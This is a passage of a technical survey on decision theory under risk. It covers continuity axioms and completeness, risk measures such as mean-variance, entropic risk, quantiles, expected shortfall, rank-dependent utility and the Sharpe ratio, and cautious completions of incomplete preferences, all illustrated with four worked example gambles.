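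Now suppose V and W are unranked. By the first step, V is strictly better than Y or strictly worse than X. The two cases are mirror images, so we can assume V ≻ Y. The first step, applied to V ≻ Y, then implies that W is strictly better than Y, since W cannot be strictly worse than V. So Y is strictly worse than both V and W. The set of gambles strictly worse than both is open. It is also closed, because it equals the set of gambles weakly worse than both. If a gamble weakly worse than both tied with V, W would be at least as good as V, which is impossible because they are unranked, and the same holds with V and W swapped. The set contains Y, so it is again the whole space, which would make V strictly worse than itself.

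For the torn agent, the two requirements conflict at a sure payment of √2000. As the payment rises from 40, the agent prefers B until the payment reaches √2000, and just above that it cannot rank the two. At exactly √2000, the closed sets require B to be at least as good as the payment, because B is better than every smaller one. The open sets rule out a strict preference for B, because that preference would have to extend to slightly larger payments. The two would therefore have to tie, but B has strictly higher expected utility under the square root. Complete preferences avoid the problem because the payments worse than B and the payments better than B meet at a payment that ties with B.

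Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, gives a version in terms of mixtures. Let ≿ be a reflexive and transitive relation over gambles on a finite set of payoffs, with at least one strict preference, and suppose that it satisfies independence. If it satisfies any two of these axioms, it satisfies the third:

1. **Mixture continuity.** For all X, Y and Z, the set of α in [0, 1] for which αX + (1 − α)Y ≿ Z is closed.
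2. **The Archimedean axiom.** If X ≻ Y, then for every Z there is some α strictly between 0 and 1 for which αX + (1 − α)Z ≻ Y.
3. **Completeness.**

Dubra shows that, given independence, the first two axioms give the closed and open sets that Schmeidler's theorem requires, then applies the theorem. In terms of the wedge, mixture continuity means that the wedge includes its edges, and the Archimedean axiom means that no strictly favourable change lies on an edge. The agent must therefore be indifferent to changes on the edges, so the reverses of those changes are also in the wedge. This is possible only if the two edges form a straight line, which makes the wedge a half-plane and the preferences complete.

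### Sure payments of 60, 50 and 0

First-order dominance ranks a sure 60 above a sure 50. The Archimedean axiom requires some mixture of 60 and 0, short of certainty, to dominate the sure 50 too. No such mixture does, because each has some chance of paying less than 50. Even a 99.9999 per cent chance of 60 is unranked against a sure 50. Ranking by the mean puts the mixture first once the chance of 60 exceeds about 83.3 per cent, and ranking by the expected square root of the payoff does so above about 91.3 per cent.

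First-order dominance still satisfies mixture continuity. The mixture weakly dominates 50 only when the chance of 60 is 1, and 50 weakly dominates the mixture only when that chance is 0. Each of these sets of chances is a single point and therefore closed. But first-order dominance violates the Archimedean axiom, as any incomplete relation that satisfies the other conditions must, by Dubra's theorem.

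All the rankings in the next table are transitive and satisfy independence. In the last row, a variant of the torn agent ranks one gamble above another only when it has higher expected utility under both utility functions, and is indifferent only when the two gambles have equal expected utility under both.

| Ranking | Complete | Mixture continuity | Archimedean axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
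| Lowest chance of the worst outcome first | Yes | No | No |
| First-order dominance | No | Yes | No |
| Torn agent | No | Yes | No |
| Torn agent, strict agreement only | No | No | Yes |

### Later generalisations

Other researchers have removed most of Dubra's assumptions. In *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, McCarthy and Mikkola (2018) extend the result to infinitely many dimensions, using a modestly stronger Archimedean condition. Without the stronger condition, they show only that comparability is an equivalence relation. The gambles then fall into separate groups, and two gambles are ranked exactly when they belong to the same group.

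Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, show that the two continuity axioms imply completeness even without independence or full transitivity. It is enough that indifference is transitive and that a strict preference still holds when either option is replaced by one indifferent to it. So giving up expected utility for another theory of risk does not by itself allow incomplete preferences.

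Schmeidler's theorem also has a converse. If every relation that meets Schmeidler's conditions on a space is complete, the space must be connected. Khan and Uyanık (2018) include this converse in a broader set of results in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*. In *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, Giarlotta and Watson (2020) use the topology that the preferences generate, so there is no need to choose one in advance.

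Under the conditions of Schmeidler's theorem, the two kinds of continuity together imply completeness. Eliaz and Ok showed that choices from a few menus can be evidence against completeness, so assuming both kinds of continuity is a substantive claim about behaviour. This supports Khan and Uyanık, who consider it a mistake to treat continuity as a technical convenience, as economists often do because no finite number of observations can refute it.

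### Which continuity axiom to give up

Anyone who wants to allow unranked pairs must drop either the Archimedean axiom or mixture continuity. Galaabaatar and colleagues quote Aumann's view that the two axioms are "equally plausible". They call incomplete preferences "fragile" if an arbitrarily small change can replace a strict preference with no ranking at all, which happens without the Archimedean axiom. Preferences are "flimsy" if options that the agent can rank come arbitrarily close to one that the agent cannot rank, which can happen without mixture continuity.

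Fragility can be a serious defect or a trivial one. Under first-order dominance, a one-in-a-billion chance of getting nothing undoes the preference for 60 over 50, because the class includes agents who care only about receiving at least 50. Someone with such preferences would be extraordinarily cautious. The torn agent's strict preferences, by contrast, are fragile only where one of the two functions ties exactly, as with B and a sure √2000. The agent clearly prefers B to a sure payment a fraction of a cent smaller, so an observer could hardly detect the violation.

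Evren instead keeps strict preference open. In his theorem, X ≻ Y exactly when X has strictly higher expected utility than Y under every function in a compact set. A practical advantage is that maximising the expected value of any one of these functions always leads to an unbeaten option. But B and a sure √2000 become unranked, even though B has higher expected utility under one function and equal expected utility under the other. Evren accepts that this is a drawback if the theorem is meant as a standard for how people should choose.

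Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni showed how to combine a closed weak preference with an open strict preference. They take strict preference as basic and define weak preference separately, so X can be weakly preferred to Y, and Y not weakly preferred to X, without X being strictly preferred to Y. This avoids Schmeidler's theorem by giving up the usual link between the two relations. But as Evren points out, it doesn't settle which relation should guide the agent's choices when the two differ.

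## Risk criteria that assign one number to each gamble

Stochastic dominance leaves some pairs of gambles unranked because it ranks a pair only when people with many different attitudes to risk would agree on the order. A criterion that fixes one attitude can give every gamble a score. Ranking by score is complete, as ranking by the mean is, because any two numbers can be compared. Laudagé and Liebrich see this as the practical advantage of a risk measure over a dominance relation, since a risk measure always leads to a decision.

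Unlike the mean, a score can account for risk, and it can depend on every payoff and probability. The criteria in common use differ in how they weight the parts of a distribution, which gambles have a score, and whether they respect dominance. A criterion respects dominance if a dominated gamble never scores higher than the gamble that dominates it, though the two may tie. Among the four gambles, a criterion that respects first-order dominance can't rank D above B. If it also respects second-order dominance, it can't rank C above A or D above C either.

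### Expected utility

The certainty equivalent is the expected-utility score expressed in money. It exists if u is defined at every payoff and expected utility is finite. Square-root utility therefore excludes negative payoffs, and logarithmic utility also excludes zero.

Completeness does not depend on risk aversion. An agent with utility u(x) = x² values B at 72.11, D at 58.31, C at 53.85 and A at 50. This ranking respects first-order dominance but reverses the second-order dominance ranking of A, C and D. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model*, give the general rule that expected utility respects first-order dominance exactly when u never falls, and second-order dominance exactly when u is also concave.

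### Mean minus a multiple of the variance

A simpler approach is to charge a fixed price k for each unit of variance:

$$V_k(X) = \mu - k\sigma^2$$

This score exists for every gamble with a finite variance. It penalizes spread in either direction, and a larger k increases the penalty. With k = 0.02, A scores 50, C scores 42, D scores 32 and B scores 28.

The ranking is complete, but it puts D above B, although B differs from D only in having a better prize. When each unit of variance lowers the score by 0.02, B's extra variance subtracts 14, more than the 10 that the better prize adds to the mean. For a coin toss with a lower payoff of 20, the score peaks when the higher payoff is 70 and falls after that. A coin toss between 20 and 130 scores 14.5, less than a sure 20.

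To see where the problem comes from, suppose one payoff x, with probability p, rises by a small amount ε. The score then changes by about

$$p\,\varepsilon\,\big[1 - 2k(x-\mu)\big]$$

The bracket is negative if x exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2k), which is 25 when k is 0.02. For B's prize of 100, it is 1 − 0.04 × 40 = −0.6. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, cite an earlier result that the criterion respects "more is better" among gambles with no payoff further above the mean than this limit. If a gamble has a payoff beyond the limit, raising that payoff slightly lowers the gamble's score. A and C are within the limit for k = 0.02, but B and D are not. A smaller k raises the limit. B scores above D if k is below 1/70, but for any positive k there is some other pair of gambles in which the better one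 scores lower.

One repair replaces the negative brackets with zero, which has the same effect as ignoring the part of each payoff above some ceiling. The ceiling is 70 for both B and D, so D no longer beats B but ties with it at 32.5. Wang and colleagues object that a rational agent facing such a choice many times would always take the better gamble. Their version sets a positive minimum for every bracket. If the minimum is 0.1, B scores 34.125 and D scores 33.125, while A and C keep their scores of 50 and 42.

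Another repair is to penalise only the payoffs below the mean. The absolute semideviation is the average amount by which the payoff falls short of the mean, counting higher payoffs as zero:

$$\bar\delta = E[\max(\mu - X,\,0)]$$

It is 0 for A, 20 for B, 10 for C and 15 for D. *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1997) defines the score as the mean minus λ times this quantity. The score respects second-order dominance for every λ from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, A scores 50, B and C score 40, and D scores 35. The fault can return when λ is larger. With λ = 3, B scores 0 and D scores 5.

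### The entropic risk measure

The entropic risk measure, stated here on the payoff scale, is

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta > 0$$

The entropic measure is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility. It respects both first- and second-order dominance, since exponential utility is increasing and concave. For small β it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, so β = 0.04 is comparable to k = 0.02. With that β, A scores 50, C scores 42.73, B scores 36.33 and D scores 35.16. C's score is close to its variance score of 42, but B is now above D, because raising a payoff always raises the score.

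A larger β means more aversion to risk. The score approaches the worst payoff as β grows and the mean as β shrinks toward zero. Adding a sure amount to every payoff adds the same amount to the score, so existing wealth does not affect the ranking, but scaling the payoffs can change it. At a tenth of the original stakes, where A pays 5 and B pays 2 or 10, an agent with β = 0.04 values B at 5.68 and prefers it to A.

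*Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018) defines the entropic measure for gambles with bounded payoffs. The measure extends to other gambles, but some have losses so large that they score −∞ even though their mean and variance are finite. A theorem in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) explains why some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Under both the entropic measure and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, two independent gambles taken together score the sum of their separate scores. But if a certainty equivalent must cover all gambles whose moments are all finite, only the mean has this property and respects first-order dominance. The variance formula covers all these gambles but violates dominance, and the entropic measure respects dominance only by giving some of them a score of −∞.

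### Quantiles

A quantile criterion scores a gamble by the payoff at one position in its distribution:

$$Q_\tau(X) = \min\{x : F_X(x) \ge \tau\}$$

With τ = 0.25, the score is the lowest payoff x for which the gamble has at least a 25 per cent chance of paying x or less. Banks call this quantity value at risk and usually report it as a loss, with the sign reversed.

A coin toss scores its lower payoff when τ is at most one half and its higher payoff when τ is larger. At τ = 0.25, A scores 50, C scores 30, and B and D tie at 20. At τ = 0.75, B scores 100, D scores 80, C scores 70 and A scores 50. Only τ represents the attitude to risk, because replacing payoffs with any continuous, increasing utility of them leaves the ranking unchanged (*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*, 2026).

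A gamble can have more than one median, so ranking gambles by their medians requires a convention for choosing one. Any amount from 20 to 100 is a median of B, because B has at least a one-half chance of paying that amount or less and at least a one-half chance of paying that amount or more. Choosing either end of the range gives a complete ranking, but the formula above takes the lower end, which puts A first, while the upper end would put B first.

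Quantiles have the widest domain of these criteria, because every gamble has them. The Pasadena game has no mean, but its 25 per cent quantile is −2 and its median is 2. The game ranks below A on either quantile.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński write in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* that any fixed quantile respects first-order dominance but not second-order dominance. Suppose a bond pays 100 with a 96 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. Its 5 per cent quantile is 100, because the chance of default is below 5 per cent. If an investor instead buys half of each of two such bonds, which default independently, the chance of getting 50 or less is 7.84 per cent, so the 5 per cent quantile drops to 50. Yet every risk-averse agent finds the divided investment at least as good, since its mean is the same and its payoffs are less spread out. Hamel identifies this failure to reward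 diversification as the main drawback of value at risk.

### Expected shortfall and the worst case

Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging all the payoffs up to the quantile. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define it on the payoff scale, under its other name of conditional value at risk:

$$ES_\tau(X) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau Q_t(X)\,dt$$

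For the single bond, the worst 5 per cent of cases consist of 4 percentage points of default and 1 percentage point of full payment, so the score is 20. The divided investment scores 48.4. (Laudagé and Liebrich use the opposite sign and count the level from the other end, so their 95 per cent expected shortfall describes the worst 5 per cent of cases.)

Over the worst half of cases, A scores 50, C scores 30, and B and D tie at 20, because only the lower payoff of each coin toss counts. Over the worst three-quarters, some of the higher payoff counts too. For B, the calculation is

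$$\frac{0.5 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 100}{0.75} = 46.67$$

C scores 43.33 and D scores 40, so the order is A, B, C, D. Expected shortfall respects both kinds of dominance at every level. It may still tie two gambles that differ only in their better cases, as it does with B and D over the worst half. Every gamble with a finite mean has a score. A small τ makes the criterion very cautious, and at τ = 1 the score is the mean.

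At the other extreme is the worst-case criterion, which scores a gamble by its lowest payoff:

$$W(X) = \min X$$

If there is no lowest payoff, the score is the highest amount that the gamble is certain to match or exceed. The score exists when losses are bounded. On the four gambles, it gives the same scores as expected shortfall over the worst half, and it respects both kinds of dominance. But it depends only on which payoffs are possible, not on how likely they are. A gamble that pays 19 with a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise 1,000,000 scores 19, so it ranks below D.

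### Yaari's dual theory and rank-dependent utility

Quantiles, expected shortfall and the worst case are all special cases of Yaari's dual theory, in which a function g transforms the chance of exceeding each payoff level. John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, from 1982, combines this with a utility function. For a gamble with finitely many payoffs, the score is

$$R_{u,g}(X) = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\big[g(P(X \ge x_i)) - g(P(X > x_i))\big]$$

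Setting u(x) = x gives the dual theory, and setting g(p) = p gives expected utility. The next table lists several other criteria that are special cases of the dual theory, each with its function g and the weight g(½) that it puts on the higher payoff of a coin toss.

| Criterion | g(p) | Weight on the higher payoff | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 1/2 | 60 |
| Expected shortfall, worst three-quarters | 0 up to p = 1/4, then a straight line up to 1 | 1/3 | 46.67 |
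| Average of the lower result from two plays | p² | 1/4 | 40 |
| 25 per cent quantile | 0 up to p = 3/4, then 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Worst case | 0 below p = 1, then 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 75 per cent quantile | 0 up to p = 1/4, then 1 | 1 | 100 |

The third row is an example of a method that Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) use in *Order-Grad* to train language models on mathematics problems. They draw several results, sort them and give each rank a weight. Weight on the lowest results produces caution, and weight on the highest produces risk-taking. The average of the higher result from two plays is 50 for A, 80 for B, 60 for C and 65 for D, which puts A last.

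Rank-dependent utility always respects first-order dominance. Wang and Wu report that it also respects second-order dominance when u is concave and g is convex, meaning that the graph of g never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. The worst case respects second-order dominance with any increasing u. The convexity condition explains why expected shortfall respects second-order dominance but quantiles do not. The g for expected shortfall is convex because it is flat at first and then rises steadily, whereas a quantile's g jumps to 1 partway along and stays there. Some papers, including *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021), instead transform the chance of getting a given payoff or less, so a cautious function is concave in those papers.

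The two sources of caution can produce a preference that neither produces alone. For a convex g with g(½) = 0.4, the dual theory ranks B above A, and so does square-root utility without any transformation of probabilities. If the agent has both, B's score is

$$\big(0.6\sqrt{20} + 0.4\sqrt{100}\big)^2 = 44.67$$

C scores 44.00 and D scores 39.20, so the agent now prefers A, which still scores 50.

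For bounded payoffs, and utilities that are finite on them, both theories give every gamble a score. Yaari takes completeness as an axiom and uses it to derive the score. He assumes it for all random payoffs, including those with infinitely many values. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) shows that such a theory can be built by assuming completeness only for random payoffs with finitely many values.

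Respect for higher orders of dominance is much rarer. Wang and Wu prove that a rank-dependent criterion respects third-order dominance only if it is the worst case, or has the form

$$\lambda E[u(X)] + (1-\lambda)\min u(X), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

with a suitably curved u. Expected shortfall is not of this form. Over the worst three-quarters of cases, it gives 46.67 to the earlier gamble Q, which usually pays 60 but can pay 20, and only 40 to P, which dominates Q at the third order.

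### Leaving the parameter open

All these criteria are complete only after someone has fixed the parameter. Requiring agreement across every possible value leads back to dominance. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) states the two main equivalences, which on the payoff scale are:

$$X \text{ first-order dominates } Y \iff Q_\tau(X) \ge Q_\tau(Y) \ \text{ for every } \tau$$

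$$X \text{ second-order dominates } Y \iff ES_\tau(X) \ge ES_\tau(Y) \ \text{ for every } \tau$$

Here τ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The first equivalence holds because a quantile function is a distribution function with the axes swapped, so if one gamble's distribution curve is never higher than the other's, its quantiles are never lower.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński derive the second from a formula that links expected shortfall to the average deficit below a target t:

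$$\tau\,ES_\tau(X) = \max_t \big\{\tau t - E[\max(t - X,\,0)]\big\}$$

For B and τ = 0.75, the maximum is at t = 100, where the average deficit is 40. The maximum is therefore 75 − 40 = 35, and dividing by 0.75 gives 46.67 again. A gamble with smaller deficits at every target has a higher expected shortfall at every level. The converse also holds, so comparing gambles by their deficits at all targets gives the same ranking as comparing them by expected shortfall at all levels.

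The ranking by expected shortfall changes as the share of worst cases grows:

| Share of worst cases | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | A, C, then B and D tied |
| Between 50% and 66.7% | A, C, B, D |
| Between 66.7% and 80% | A, B, C, D |
| Above 80% | B, A, C, D |

The ranking of B and C reverses at 66.7 per cent, and the ranking of A and B reverses at 80 per cent. No other pair reverses, and these two are the only pairs that second-order dominance leaves unranked.

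The variance formula's rankings also depend on k. For the formula to rank two gambles the same way at every k from 0 upwards amounts to mean–variance dominance. B falls below A when k passes 0.00625, below C at about 0.0083 and below D at about 0.0143, so mean–variance dominance leaves all three pairs unranked.

A decision maker who can narrow the range of levels without choosing a single one will rank more pairs. An investor whose concern lies somewhere between the worst half and the worst three-quarters of cases will rank A above B, because A is better at every level in that range. The investor still cannot rank B against C, because the range includes 66.7 per cent.

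### The ratio of mean to standard deviation

Investors often divide the mean by the standard deviation, usually after subtracting the return on a safe asset. The result is the Sharpe ratio:

$$S(X) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

If nothing is subtracted, C scores 2.5, D scores 1.67 and B scores 1.5. A has no score because its standard deviation is zero. The ratio is therefore complete on gambles with a finite, positive variance, but not on all four gambles here.

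Counting 50/0 as +∞ would put A first, but it would also give every positive sure payment the same score. Then 1 for sure would tie with 50 for sure and beat C, which never pays less than 30. A criterion that scores sure gains this way and respects first-order dominance cannot distinguish the four gambles, because each pays at least 20 and so must score at least as high as 20 for sure, which scores +∞.

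The ratio ranks D above B even where it is defined. *Safety Third* (2015) gives an example closer to investment returns. An asset has a mean return of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its ratio is 0.1. Adding a one-in-10,000 chance of a bonus of 0.25 lowers the ratio to 0.0995, although the bonus can only make the investor richer. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) offers a modified ratio that respects second-order dominance.

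### A cap on the chance of a loss

Another common criterion maximises the mean subject to a limit on the probability of disaster:

$$\max E[X] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(X < d) \le \alpha$$

Suppose any payoff below d = 25 is a disaster and the agent accepts at most a 10 per cent chance of one. A and C meet this condition and tie because both have a mean of 50. B and D each have a 50 per cent chance of paying 20, so neither is acceptable. The rule does not rank B and D against each other, so an agent who can choose only between them cannot use it to decide.

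Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, gives an example with two risky assets in which no mixture keeps the probability of ruin below 35 per cent, so the portfolio problem has no solution if the cap is stricter than that. Arzac also points out that no utility function can represent a fixed cap, because such a cap violates continuity and independence. It violates continuity because a gamble that exceeds the cap even slightly remains unacceptable however high its mean.

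One way to complete the ranking is to compare safety first and the mean second. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, proposes this for rice farmers in the Philippines, for whom a bad enough year could mean selling the water buffalo that ploughs the land. In farming, there may be no technique that is safe enough, and then a cap alone gives no advice. Roumasset ranks techniques by the pair

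$$\big(\,1 - \max\{\alpha,\,F_X(d)\},\ \ E[X]\,\big)$$

and looks at the second number only if the first numbers are equal. All techniques within the cap tie on safety, so the mean decides among them. Among those that break it, the safest comes first. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the pairs are (0.9, 50) for A and C, (0.5, 60) for B and (0.5, 50) for D. The ranking is A and C tied, then B, then D.

This ranking is complete on all gambles with a finite mean, but it uses two numbers for each gamble, and no single real number could replace them across all such gambles. It respects first-order dominance but not second-order dominance. For example, a coin toss between 0 and 48 ranks above a sure 24, because the sure payment is certain to fall below 25. A related rule in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) sets no acceptable level of risk and always compares the probability of safety first, then expected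 utility given safety.

Arzac's alternative keeps to one number by replacing the cap with a fixed penalty c for disaster:

$$E[X] - c\,P(X < d)$$

The agent can now trade safety against the mean. B scores 60 − c/2, so it ranks above A if the penalty c is less than 20 and below A if c is more. The criterion is expected utility with a utility function that jumps at d. It satisfies first-order dominance but not second-order dominance.

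### The criteria compared

The table uses the values of d and α given above, a convex g with g(½) = 0.4, and the square root as the utility function in rank-dependent utility. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Criterion | Where it is complete | The four gambles, best first | Respects first-order dominance | Respects second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, square root | Non-negative payoffs, finite expected utility | B 52.36, A 50, C 47.91, D 45 | Yes | Yes |
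| Expected utility, logarithm | Positive payoffs, finite expected utility | A 50, C 45.83, B 44.72, D 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus 0.02 × variance | Finite variance | A 50, C 42, D 32, B 28 | No | No |
| Mean minus absolute semideviation | Finite mean | A 50, B = C 40, D 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic, β = 0.04 | Bounded payoffs | A 50, C 42.73, B 36.33, D 35.16 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 per cent quantile | All gambles | A 50, C 30, B = D 20 | Yes | No |
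| Expected shortfall, worst half | Finite mean | A 50, C 30, B = D 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Expected shortfall, worst three-quarters | Finite mean | A 50, B 46.67, C 43.33, D 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Bounded losses | A 50, C 30, B = D 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Yaari's dual theory | Bounded payoffs | B 52, A 50, C 46, D 44 | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-dependent utility | Bounded, non-negative payoffs | A 50, B 44.67, C 44.00, D 39.20 | Yes | Yes |
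| Mean divided by standard deviation | Finite, positive variance | C 2.5, D 1.67, B 1.5; A has no score | No | No |
| Mean under a cap on disaster | Only among gambles within the cap | A = C; B and D unacceptable and unranked | Yes, within the cap | Yes, within the cap |
| Safety first, then the mean | Finite mean | A = C, B, D | Yes | No |

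## Making a partial ranking complete, and what this does to fidelity

Different criteria put the four gambles in different orders, so no agent can agree with all of them. A criterion has fidelity to an agent if it treats every pair as the agent does, which includes leaving a pair unranked when the agent does. It can fall short in three ways:

- It ranks a pair differently from the agent. Ranking by the mean ties A and D, but any agent with strictly concave utility strictly prefers A.
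- It leaves unranked a pair that the agent ranks. Second-order dominance does not rank A and B, although an agent with logarithmic utility prefers A.
- It ranks a pair that the agent leaves unranked. Square-root utility puts B above A, but the agent torn between the square root and the logarithm has no ranking of the two.

The table counts these failures over the six pairs of gambles. "Missing" pairs are ones that only the agent ranks, and "added" pairs are ones that only the criterion ranks.

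| Agent | Mean | Second-order dominance | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 3 different | 2 missing | None | 2 different |
| Logarithmic utility | 5 different | 2 missing | 2 different | None |
| Torn between the two | 3 different, 2 added | None | 2 added | 2 added |

Second-order dominance matches the torn agent's preferences only on these four gambles. For instance, the torn agent prefers B to a sure 40, but second-order dominance does not rank that pair.

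If an agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, expected utility with the agent's own utility function is complete, takes risk into account, and ranks every pair of options as the agent does. Agents with complete preferences of another kind, such as those of Yaari's dual theory, can also have a criterion that matches their preferences exactly. So taking risk into account does not by itself require a trade-off between completeness and fidelity.

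Completeness and fidelity conflict when there is no single known attitude to risk. An adviser may not know whether a client's utility function is the square root or the logarithm. Any complete ranking could then be wrong about A and B, while second-order dominance certainly omits a preference the client has. If the client is torn between A and B, every complete ranking adds a preference the client doesn't have. If the adviser has one client of each kind, ranking A above B overrules one client, ranking B above A overrules the other, and a tie overrules both.

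### What a completion adds

A completion of a partial ranking is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all of the partial ranking's strict preferences and ties and ranks the remaining pairs. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) lists papers by Edward Szpilrajn from 1930 and Kotaro Suzumura from 1976 among the earliest on when completions exist. Szpilrajn's extension theorem implies that every reflexive and transitive ranking has a completion. Suzumura showed that a condition weaker than transitivity, Suzumura consistency, is necessary and sufficient for a completion to exist.

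The proof extends the ranking one pair at a time. Suppose the torn agent puts B above A. Transitivity then requires B to be above everything that A is at least as good as, including C. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would need a chain of existing preferences from A down to B, and the agent would then already have ranked A at least as high as B. The same step works for each remaining unranked pair. When there are infinitely many pairs, the proof relies on the axiom of choice.

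The torn agent ranks A above C, C above D, and B above D. In a completion, B can come first, tie with A, fall between A and C, tie with C, or fall between C and D. All five completions preserve the agent's existing rankings, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. Choosing one means adding comparisons of B with A and C that the agent has not made.

The theorem also does not guarantee independence. One completion of the torn agent's preferences ranks B above A, but ranks a coin toss between A and D above one between B and D. Practical methods of completing a ranking therefore add a rule that ranks all the unranked pairs at once.

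### Choosing or averaging utility functions

One such rule is to rank by expected utility with a single function, which keeps both independence and continuity. The torn agent could use

$$u(x) = \sqrt{x} + w \log x$$

with some positive weight w. Each of these functions gives a completion, because a weighted sum of two expected utilities respects everything on which the two agree. But w settles the open pairs. B ranks above A if w is below about 1.48, and above C if w is below about 12.9.

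The ranking that equal weights give depends on the unit of money, so equal weights are not neutral. With w = 1 and the payoffs as given, the order is B, A, C, D. If the same payoffs are counted in hundreds, each square root shrinks to a tenth of its size, while each logarithm falls by a constant. The logarithm then has more influence on the order, and w = 1 gives A, B, C, D, which neither function gives on its own. Rescaling both functions to run from 0 at 20 to 1 at 100 removes the dependence on the unit, and equal weights again give A, B, C, D. However, the order then depends on the choice of 20 and 100 as endpoints.

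Certainty equivalents are already amounts of money, so the agent could average them instead. The averages are 50 for A, 48.54 for B, 46.87 for C and 42.50 for D. However, this ranking violates independence. B ties with a sure 48.54, but a coin toss between the two has an average certainty equivalent of only 48.51.

### Taking the lowest certainty equivalent

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, start from a different rule, "when in doubt, go with certainty". They consider an agent who prefers more money to less and whose incomplete preferences have an expected multi-utility representation, with a set U of utility functions. A cautious completion of these preferences must meet three conditions:

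1. It is complete and transitive, ranks larger sure payments higher, and gives every gamble a certainty equivalent.
2. If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, so does the completion.
3. If the agent does not find X at least as good as a sure payment, the completion ranks the sure payment at least as high as X.

They prove that exactly one ranking meets all three, and that it scores each gamble by its lowest certainty equivalent:

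$$V(X) = \inf_{u \in U} CE_u(X)$$

Suppose the completion valued X at some amount v above the lowest certainty equivalent. For any sure payment between the two, at least one function in U ranks X below that payment, so the third condition puts the payment at least as high as X. But X ties with v, so a smaller sure payment would rank at least as high as a larger one, which is impossible if more money is better. Now suppose v were below the lowest certainty equivalent. Some sure payment larger than v would then rank below X under every function in U, so the second condition would rule out this value too.

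For the torn agent, the logarithm always gives the lower certainty equivalent, so the cautious ranking is A, C, B, D. When every function in the set has constant relative risk aversion, as these two do, the cautious agent behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with the most risk-averse function. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) characterises cautious preferences more broadly, as the least risk-averse preferences that are at least as risk averse as every preference in the set.

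The cautious completion loses fidelity in two ways here. First, it can turn a strict preference into a tie, because the second condition preserves only weak preferences. The torn agent strictly prefers B to a sure √2000 (about 44.72), but the cautious ranking ties them. Second, it hides the agent's indecision. An observer who saw only the completed ranking would conclude that the agent had logarithmic utility and had never been torn.

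The cautious ranking departs from expected utility when different functions give the lowest value for different gambles. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the functions −e^(−0.0002x) and x^0.8 to explain a well-known experimental result. Many people prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. This pattern violates independence, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four.

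| Gamble | Value under −e^(−0.0002x) | Value under x^0.8 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

Caution lowers the value of the 80 per cent gamble but cannot lower the value of a sure payment, because all the functions agree on its value. Instead of independence, the cautious ranking satisfies a weaker axiom. If a gamble is at least as good as a sure payment, it remains so when both are mixed with the same third gamble. The later paper *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) uses the same combination of caution and uncertainty about utility to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it.

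Maccheroni had earlier proposed scoring each gamble by its lowest expected utility. This sounds similar but can give the opposite answer. Suppose both of the torn agent's utility functions are scaled to run from 0 at 20 to 1 at 100. A then has a utility of 0.47 under the square root and 0.57 under the logarithm, while B has 0.5 under both. B ranks first because its lowest value, 0.5, is higher than A's, 0.47. The rule is meant to be pessimistic, but it ranks the riskier gamble first here because the square root, the less risk-averse function, gives a sure 50 the lower utility on this scale.

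An agent could also use the highest certainty equivalent. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) calls the lowest value the "strong" certainty equivalent and the highest the "weak" one. For the torn agent, the highest value always comes from the square root, which gives the ranking B, A, C, D. Incomplete preferences are compatible with either rule, so choosing the cautious rule (lowest value) over the bold one (highest value) is a further decision about risk.

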